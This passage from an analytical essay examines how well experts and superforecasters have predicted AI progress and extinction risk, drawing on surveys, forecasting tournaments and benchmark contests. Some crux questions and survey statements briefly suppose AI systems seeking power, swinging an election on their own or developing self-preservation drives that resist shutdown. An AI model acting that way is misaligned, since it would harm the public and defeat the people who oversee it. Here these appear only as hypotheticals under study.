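Each expects the other to do the moving. The sceptic is 99% sure that testers will find nothing, in which case the concerned forecaster drops to 22%, so the sceptic expects the gap to shrink by 2.9 points. The concerned forecaster sees a one-in-four chance of the sceptic rising to 1%, which shrinks the expected gap by only 0.2 points. The average of the two is about 1.5 points, or 6% of the gap. If the finding does come, the gap in points actually widens, from 25 to 33, even though the sceptic's estimate has gone up tenfold. (Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions on a logarithmic scale partly for this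 reason, since a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can mean more than one from 15% to 18%.)

The actual forecasts for some of the proposed cruxes are more revealing than the 5% figure. The table gives group medians, which may come from different people, so its rows don't fit the formula exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
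|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group reports the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| At least two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
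| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

A theoretical solution to alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2%, but wouldn't change the median sceptic's. The sceptics would respond to demonstrations, such as a developer shutting down an expensive system because it had sought power, or an AI swinging an election on its own. Fast economic growth, which commentators often argue about, was useless as a crux for the median member of each group.

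Each side's most informative question for 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would treat such a change mostly as a sign of important new evidence rather than as pressure to conform, but they couldn't separate the two. Either way, the views of eleven concerned researchers don't amount to eleven independent judgments, and the superforecasters' views aren't fully independent of one another either.

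These numbers are rough because one or two people can shift the median in a group of eleven, and participants spent about ten minutes on most questions. For example, the concerned group gave a 40% chance to a ten-minute version of the METR question and 25% to a nearly identical one-hour version.

### A difference in style, or in starting assumptions

The two groups differed in what they counted as evidence, which is the finding most relevant to foxes and hedgehogs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for prediction. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one sceptic who complained that the other side spent too much time on "doom-loop scenarios" built from theories that would probably turn out to be irrelevant. This difference resembles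 Karnofsky's contrast between sequence and cluster thinking, and could suggest that the concerned participants were hedgehogs and the sceptics were foxes.

The participants' own arguments don't fit that conclusion well. The concerned side gave several reasons that don't all depend on each other: progress is fast, nobody knows how to align advanced systems, companies have incentives to be careless, and base rates are a poor guide to transformative technology. The sceptics' main argument was itself about a chain of events. They said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, so the combined probability must be small. One concerned participant replied that "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival also requires many things to go right. Both sides were multiplying probabilities along a chain, but they disagreed about whether the chain led to extinction or survival.

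The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction within a few decades unlikely. The concerned group started from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived. Humans, for example, wiped out large mammals on most continents. One concerned participant lowered a forecast after learning more about how often other animals had died out once humans appeared. Both camps were therefore taking an outside view, in that they reasoned from past cases, but they disagreed about which cases resemble AI.

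Their long-range forecasts support the same conclusion. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the median date at which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics. When the researchers extended the period to a thousand years and included other disasters, such as AI causing the population to halve or well-being to collapse, the median probabilities were 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics.

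A general distrust of theory would not easily explain that 30%. Nobody has data on AI disasters in the year 2600, so a person who gives no weight to untested arguments would have little reason to worry about them either. An assumption that things happen slowly explains the pattern much better, though not completely. The sceptics gave the lack of real-life examples as a separate reason for low estimates, and distrust of theory may be part of why they expected everything to take so long.

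*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about debates on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts disagreements about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Most of what divided the 22 participants would fit under factual and causal premises: how fast AI will surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The participants also disagreed about how much weight a long argument deserves, which fits none of the four categories because it is a dispute about method.

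Because the researchers chose participants for their conclusions, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the two groups reason. The case for extinction from AI is mostly theoretical, so a person could hardly reach an estimate of 25% without trusting some theoretical argument, and a person who distrusted all such arguments would naturally land below 1%. Selecting people by their estimates is therefore close to selecting them by how much they trust theory about AI, even if the two groups reason identically about everything else. The groups also differed in profession and social circle, because most of the sceptics were superforecasters and the concerned participants came largely through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community around it. The project can't show how AI experts or forecasters in general divide.

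A better test would have the same people assess an unrelated subject, such as nuclear strategy or monetary policy. If the concerned group again gave more credit to long arguments, that would suggest a lasting style of reasoning; if not, the difference was specific to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this as a question for future research, along with whether trust in theoretical arguments is associated with forecasting accuracy.

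The eight-week project could not show which camp was more accurate, because almost none of the forecasts had an outcome yet. Most of the short-run questions resolve by 2030. Even then, the institute leaves open how much a camp that was right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100. The project was good at drawing out what people believed and the reasons they gave for it. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, presents the project as a study of the limits of the method.

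### Whether AI experts fall into two clusters

Twenty-two people chosen because they disagree will look like two camps whether or not the wider field is split. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a broader group of 111 people. About two-thirds were academic researchers in AI or related fields, 16% worked in industry, and 9% (roughly ten people) were AI safety researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and about 10% replied.

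The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews. In the "controllable tool" view, future AI systems will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and catastrophic risks are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

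The evidence for two clusters consists of correlations between answers. For example, people who agreed that AI systems will be mere tools also tended to agree that the risks are overstated. But the same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly along a single line from unworried to very worried, so they don't imply separate groups. Height and weight are also correlated, yet people don't fall into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one. To show clusters, Field would have to show that respondents bunch together with few in between, and the paper reports no such grouping.

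The published figures suggest that many respondents fall between the two camps. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with a central statement from each supposed worldview. The standard deviations for the nine statements run from 1.03 to 1.32. They would be 2 if respondents had split equally between 1 and 5, and about 1.4 if they had used all five answers equally. This rules out a field split between extremes, but not two moderate camps, because half the sample at 2 and half at 4 would give a standard deviation of exactly 1.

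The safety researchers may also account for some of the correlations. They averaged 1.57 on whether the risks are overstated, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry, and they differed just as much from the others on whether people can always turn AI off. By a rough calculation, ten people this far from the rest would create a correlation of about .15 between the two statements even if everyone else's answers were unrelated. Field's chart includes only correlations of .25 or more, so the safety researchers can't be the whole explanation.

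Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. People less familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue similar sub-goals such as staying switched on, were more likely to think the risks overstated. Field writes in the abstract that 21% had heard of the term, but that figure covers only those who knew it at least fairly well. Field's table shows that 37% knew at least a little about it. The correlation between familiarity and opinion was only .23, which is about 5% of the variation, and the causation could run the other way, since people who think the risks are exaggerated have less reason to read about them.

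Two experiments count against unfamiliarity as the main explanation. Field randomly gave respondents one of four short readings, including a passage from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, and found no clear difference between the groups in how their opinions changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were asked to read all of Karnofsky's "most important century" series and spent hours questioning AI risk experts, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points.

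The two worldviews wouldn't correspond to foxes and hedgehogs even if they were separate clusters. "AI is a tool" and "AI is an agent" are both single ideas about what AI is, and a person could hold either one alone or as one model among several. Field comes closer to thinking style by citing the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments about very advanced systems. This contrast closely resembles the split over theory among the 22 participants, but the survey can't test for it because the nine statements measure people's beliefs but not how they reached them.

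### Uncertainty inside and between experts

A larger project asks experts for probabilities and written reasons. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEAP, a panel of 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy who answer a new set of questions every month. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer them. On many questions, each person gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile instead of a single number.

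The ranges let the researchers divide the total variation into two parts. One is how unsure each expert is, and the other is how far the experts are from each other. In the standard version of this calculation, if expert *i* has a forecast with mean *μᵢ* and variance *σᵢ*², the variance of everyone's forecasts pooled together is

total variance = average of the *σᵢ*² + variance of the *μᵢ*

Across their questions, Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation was within experts and 51% was between them. The split would be similar if one expert expected AI to assist with 10% of working hours in 2030 and another expected 26%, each with a standard deviation of 8 points. The average variance within experts and the variance between them would both be 64, so each would account for half of the total.

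The panel's answers fall between the patterns expected of hedgehogs and of foxes. Confident hedgehogs with rival theories would give narrow ranges far apart, so nearly all of the variation would be between people. Foxes who had all weighed the same considerations should give wide, overlapping ranges, with most of the variation within each person's range. The panel's typical member has more self-doubt than public arguments about AI might suggest. But the split between the two kinds of variation is an average over all 339 members, who could all be moderately uncertain or could be a mixture of very sure and very unsure people. Only comparing each person's own ranges across many questions could distinguish these cases.

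The experts disagree widely on some questions. A quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. Profession explains little of this disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely statistically significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so this panel doesn't fit the common picture of doubtful economists and excited engineers. Safety researchers may still differ from other experts, since they stood out in Field's survey and Murphy and colleagues don't report them as a separate group.

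Because the panel surveys the same people repeatedly, it can also show who changes their mind. Participants estimated how important AI will be by 2040 in the first wave, in mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026. They used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters who did. The public's average barely changed. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer.

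The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. In 2023, eight weeks of argument had barely changed a similar gap. The difference fits the sceptics' own account that they respond to what AI systems are seen to do rather than to theories about what they might do. The comparison is loose because the panels were different and the importance of AI is a much less contentious question than whether it will end civilisation.

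In the same 2026 wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Because the 2050 date is conditional, the experts' overall chance of AGI by then is about 40%, or half of 80%. Their conditional chance rises to 75% by 2065, so their overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. Experts and superforecasters are only three years apart on this question, so they don't look like two camps on timing.

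### How much depends on the wording

Dates like these depend on what the respondents took AGI to mean. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute post defines it as outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks and at no more than five times the cost. A footnote describes it as beating top human performance on most such tasks. A respondent using the footnote's description would reasonably give a later date than one using the main text's definition, even if they agreed about how fast AI will improve.

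One question from the first wave caused an open dispute. The researchers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The original paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Critics pointed out that the experts had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. An expert who was certain that progress would be ambiguous, and that 23% of the panel would call it rapid, would answer 23%. So would an expert who saw a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone would call it rapid, and otherwise expected no one to. The first expert is sure that most of the panel won't choose the rapid scenario, while the second sees a 23% chance that they will. The institute accepted the point and now says that the average expert expects 23% of the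 panel to choose the rapid scenario.

Critics also objected that the slow scenario wasn't slow and that respondents had no slower option. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a full day, and robots can make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes. One of the researchers replied that "best match" covers slower futures too, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. That answers the complaint about missing options, but if experts disagree about whether a description fits the present, some of their disagreement about 2030 is about what the words mean or what AI can already do. The 51% of variation between experts may include some of this disagreement.

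Wording probably matters most for tiny probabilities. One critic cited an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events. Experienced forecasters are presumably steadier, but the sceptics' initial estimates in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of 30 million. Their median of 0.12% shows that they thought AI catastrophe by 2100 very unlikely, but whether it was 0.12%, 0.01% or 0.5% shouldn't carry much weight.

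## Scored forecasts of AI progress

Since 2021, several groups have collected forecasts of how well AI systems would do on particular tests by particular dates, and many of those dates have passed. Most forecasters underestimated progress, and in the best-known contests AI specialists made smaller errors than superforecasters. The published results compare forecasters by profession, platform or past record rather than by thinking style, so they are only indirect evidence about foxes and hedgehogs.

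### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for the best score any system would reach on each benchmark by 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics contests. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other two tested how well systems recognise actions in videos and how well they recognise images altered to fool them.

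| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they gave a 90% chance of containing the answer. Progress on altered images was slower than they expected.

The MATH result shows how much luck can affect a single question. The best score was 6.9% when the forecasters answered, and they predicted it would rise to 12.7%. Google's Minerva model raised it to 50.3%, and Google published that result on the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked too high. But timing is a weaker explanation for the error in their 2025 forecast of 52%, which systems nearly reached three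 years early.

Low effort might explain some of the miss, since the average forecaster stood to earn about $80 per benchmark over the four years. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, which used software without that limit. Even for 2026, Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%. Eli Lifland, the *AI 2027* co-author, had also made a forecast for 2022, and said afterwards that even with better software he would very probably have put less than a 5% chance on a score that high.

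Most people would expect these forecasters to be foxes, since professional forecasters typically look at base rates, extend trends, compare expert views and leave room for surprises. Using many methods probably helped less than usual because hardly any models had been tested on MATH yet, so every method started from the same few low scores. One reader later suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. That comparison would have justified a much wider forecast, although it is easier to choose the right comparison once the answer is known.

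Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. The Hypermind forecasts for MATH were higher than he had expected, and he thought he expected faster progress than the typical researcher did. Nobody could check, because the researchers hadn't written down any predictions. So in July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for June 2023.

This time the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecast distributions. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus first, slightly ahead of Steinhardt himself. The AI experts from a large 2022 tournament come third, its superforecasters fourth and Hypermind last.

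The middle of that ranking was provisional, because the tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023. Steinhardt used newer Metaculus forecasts as a stand-in for the actual results. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts' 95th percentile. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. Both groups therefore looked overconfident, the superforecasters more so.

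He became more optimistic about experts as a result. A year earlier, he had in mind opinions from hallway conversations, whereas the tournament experts gave formal numerical forecasts with some money at stake. Experts willing to enter a tournament may also be better forecasters than their colleagues.

Steinhardt is an AI expert, but his forecasting method was closer to a fox's. He looked at overall trends, then listed separate ways systems might improve at MATH, such as better prompting, additional training on mathematics and better ways of choosing among a model's answers. He could easily imagine these adding 14 percentage points in all, and the score rose by 19. His account of the causes was only partly right. The improvement in choosing among answers didn't count, because the researchers who achieved it had used data the rules excluded. He had also forgotten that larger models would be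 trained on more data. A forecast built from several parts can be more accurate than the parts when their errors push in opposite directions, as these did.

The comparison covers only two forecasts, as he points out. Metaculus and Hypermind both pooled many people's opinions, but Metaculus did slightly better than he did and Hypermind came last.

### The 2022 tournament and its scores

The tournament Steinhardt mentions was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

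In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three are about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the last of which tests understanding of long texts. The fourth is about when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. An AI system did so in July 2025.

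| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters much more. Under Bayes' rule, each ratio in the last column is the factor by which a reader would multiply the odds that the experts' forecasts are the better guide. The four ratios multiply to about 65, so a reader who trusted the two groups equally before the results would then be 98% sure that the experts' forecasts were the better guide.

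That figure is much too high, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the four outcomes are independent. All four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, and a forecaster who underestimated that one trend would get all four questions wrong. If the four outcomes count as a single observation of typical strength, the ratio is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8, and the reader should be only 74% sure. The right figure is somewhere in between, probably closer to the lower one. The Olympiad does add some independent evidence, since writing full proofs is quite different from answering multiple-choice questions.

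The experts may have done better because they understood why models were improving, or simply because they followed the news. The first explanation would fit the argument that a good causal model helps in forecasting a new technology. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, and says the experts may have done better only because they heard about it in time. Some people in the field also know unpublished results. One participant in the contests wrote that he skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

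The climate questions suggest another explanation. People who work on a technology may tend to be optimistic about it, which makes them look insightful whenever it does well. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI.

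Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants did not beat either of two very simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Tetlock had found much the same with political experts. The overall result doesn't mean that forecasters should expect no change in AI, because that prediction would have been badly wrong for MATH scores.

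Pooling the participants' forecasts by taking their median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who does better than 84% of the others. There was weak evidence that the pooled forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. This is good evidence for combining opinions across a broad set of questions. However, pooling does little to correct an error that almost everyone makes in the same direction, as happened on the AI questions. For the MATH result, averaging the two groups' probabilities gives 15.4%, which has a squared error of 0.717, compared with an average of 0.720 for the two groups separately. The gain was small because the groups' forecasts were much closer to each other than to the outcome.

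### Why accuracy did not track beliefs about extinction

The institute had hoped to use the short-run questions to find out whose long-run views deserve more trust. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With 169 people, a correlation would normally have to be above about .15 to be significant. A strong link is therefore unlikely, but the study could easily have missed one as weak as the .09 correlation between hedgehog thinking and error in the earlier political tournament.

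The main reason for the missing link is probably that worried and unworried people made similar short-run forecasts. One reader of the institute's announcement quotes the tournament paper as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least concerned about AI. If two people give the same answers, they get the same score whatever happens.

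This is not very surprising, because people who expect equally fast progress can still disagree about whether anyone will keep control of advanced systems. Most of the 38 questions also weren't designed to measure AI progress, because the tournament covered energy, carbon capture and weapons as well. Being right about the price of hydrogen, for example, improved a forecaster's accuracy score but has no obvious bearing on AI.

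Participants who were better at predicting the *other participants'* forecasts did give lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The institute is testing this "intersubjective accuracy" as a possible early sign of who is reliable on long-range questions. High accuracy could reflect good judgment, but people with typical opinions may also find it easier to guess what others think. Until some of the longer-range questions resolve, there is little reason to treat the correlation as evidence that the risks are low.

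Some of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 to 0.91) if he doesn't. A cautious forecaster gains little each time nothing dramatic happens, and needs about 26 such results to make up for one miss of that size.

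Forecasts of AGI are still almost entirely unscored. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It also describes how much the forecasts change. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Either the researchers learned something very important in that year or their earlier estimates were unreliable.

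### Superforecasters and experts as stand-ins for foxes and hedgehogs

The institute's summary of the tournament's scoring includes no measure of how AI experts or superforecasters reason, so it does not show that hedgehogs beat foxes on AI. An AI expert can weigh many models, as Steinhardt did, and a superforecaster can rely on a single idea, such as that the world usually changes slowly.

The groups also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. One reader argued that experts who agree to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers must be unusually open to strange ideas, which could explain their higher estimates of risk. He suggested giving a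 personality test to everyone, including a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields. His explanation is plausible but can't be confirmed without such a test.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by using the reasons participants wrote down for many of their forecasts. They could have those reasons rated blind and compare the ratings with accuracy on the AI questions, separately among the experts and among the superforecasters. Comparing people within each group would largely remove the effect of the experts' greater knowledge.

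### Forecasts made since 2024

A later survey is useful because 73% of its 421 participants claimed some professional or academic experience in AI. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked them to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the results. Half the participants expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

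| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
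| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasts were much better than the ones from 2021. Of the five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exactly right, two were too low, and one was too high. The participants only had to forecast about a year ahead and had a longer history of scores to work from. Even so, the results count against the idea that AI progress is impossible to forecast, or that everyone always underestimates it.

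The participants did worse on events outside the benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half, even though they expected faster progress than most people did. Some of that error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion would have produced only $19.2 billion.

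They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time.

The forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, shows how a causal argument can make a forecast worse. Many participants reasoned that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because such scores would attract scrutiny. This theory was sensible, but the companies published high scores anyway. Epoch AI thinks the theory and a failure to extend existing trends were the two main reasons the forecast was 20 points too low.

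People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The later group was slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was not significant. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of useful work. Ege Erdil, one of the critics of Yudkowsky and Soares, has argued for multi-decade timelines. This is an important difference between his view and Lifland's, and one more year of benchmark results won't settle it.

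LEAP, the monthly panel of AI experts, has also produced a few forecasts that can be checked against events. In late 2025 its members forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert probably underestimates progress substantially.

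The 14% forecast was too low, but only by about three problems. The test had 15 problems, and the forecast amounted to solving about two of them, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The best systems before it had solved one each. A score of five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. One reader added that the earlier systems had together solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than they had collectively. The panel's forecasts also varied widely, and a quarter of its superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

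In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's estimate of the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI system can complete with an 80% success rate. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3.1 hours. This was above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

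On this measure the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, with a median date of 2028 for an eight-hour task, compared with 2030 for the experts. Superforecasters may have learned from their earlier misses, as a fox should, but these are different people from the earlier group and they answered a different question. The Forecasting Research Institute also says that when superforecasters and experts disagree, the experts still usually predict more progress. The institute plans to identify the panel's most accurate members and look at what else they believe. That could be more informative than comparing whole professions, especially if it also examines how those members reason.

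### AI systems that pool several models

AI systems now make forecasts too, and many of the best ones combine several models. Developers can run the same method on hundreds of questions, so these systems are a convenient way to test whether combining forecasts works. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), 86% of the winning systems in an autumn 2025 contest combined several forecasts. Systems that searched more sources also tended to score higher (a correlation of .42), although no single search service gave a significant advantage. These findings offer only limited support for foxes. The 86% figure means little without knowing how many of the losing systems also combined forecasts, and developers who add more sources may be working harder on everything else.

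The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and the leading AI system on a benchmark of forecasting questions. The system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final number. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the system and superforecasters are equally accurate, and the institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

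Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objects to that comparison. Its *Not So Fast* says that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas discussion and updating are essential to how they normally forecast. The criticism is fair, because working in teams and updating often both went with smaller errors in the original tournament. However, the systems have since done well against live opponents. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. It also says that the best systems do well partly by having models from different companies research parts of a question and debate the answer.

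Few of these questions are about AI. ForecastBench takes many of its questions from data on armed conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia, and the rest from prediction platforms. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the Nepali elections and a possible US attack on Iran as typical Metaculus Cup questions. So the systems' success is further evidence that pooling works on the kind of question Tetlock's volunteers answered. Language models trained on much the same text are also likely to share mistakes, as the human forecasters did on MATH.

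In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that AI is the exception to these systems' success. He writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year. He adds that some experts don't think there is a problem with AI forecasting.

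The general pattern he describes is real, but "every year" is too strong if it includes the 2025 forecasters, who got two benchmarks almost exactly right and overestimated another. The 5% forecast is weak evidence on its own. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see one in 20 such events happen, and other mathematicians must check a proof of a Millennium Problem before anyone can score the forecast. A list of famous misses also leaves out the unlikely advances that forecasters correctly expected not to happen. Testing whether AI forecasts are biased would require choosing the questions in advance and scoring all of them.

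## Public predictions checked against events

Commentators decide what to predict and how precisely, whereas tournament organisers choose the questions, set the deadlines and record every answer. A reader comparing commentators' records must therefore first find the statements that events could have proved wrong. Jotto (2022), a pseudonymous blogger, says in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that forecasters must publish their predictions beforehand, word them clearly enough that opponents will agree on whether they came true, attach probabilities, and make enough predictions to rule out luck. Jotto compares people who skip these steps to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can know when it will come, and takes credit after every fall in the market.

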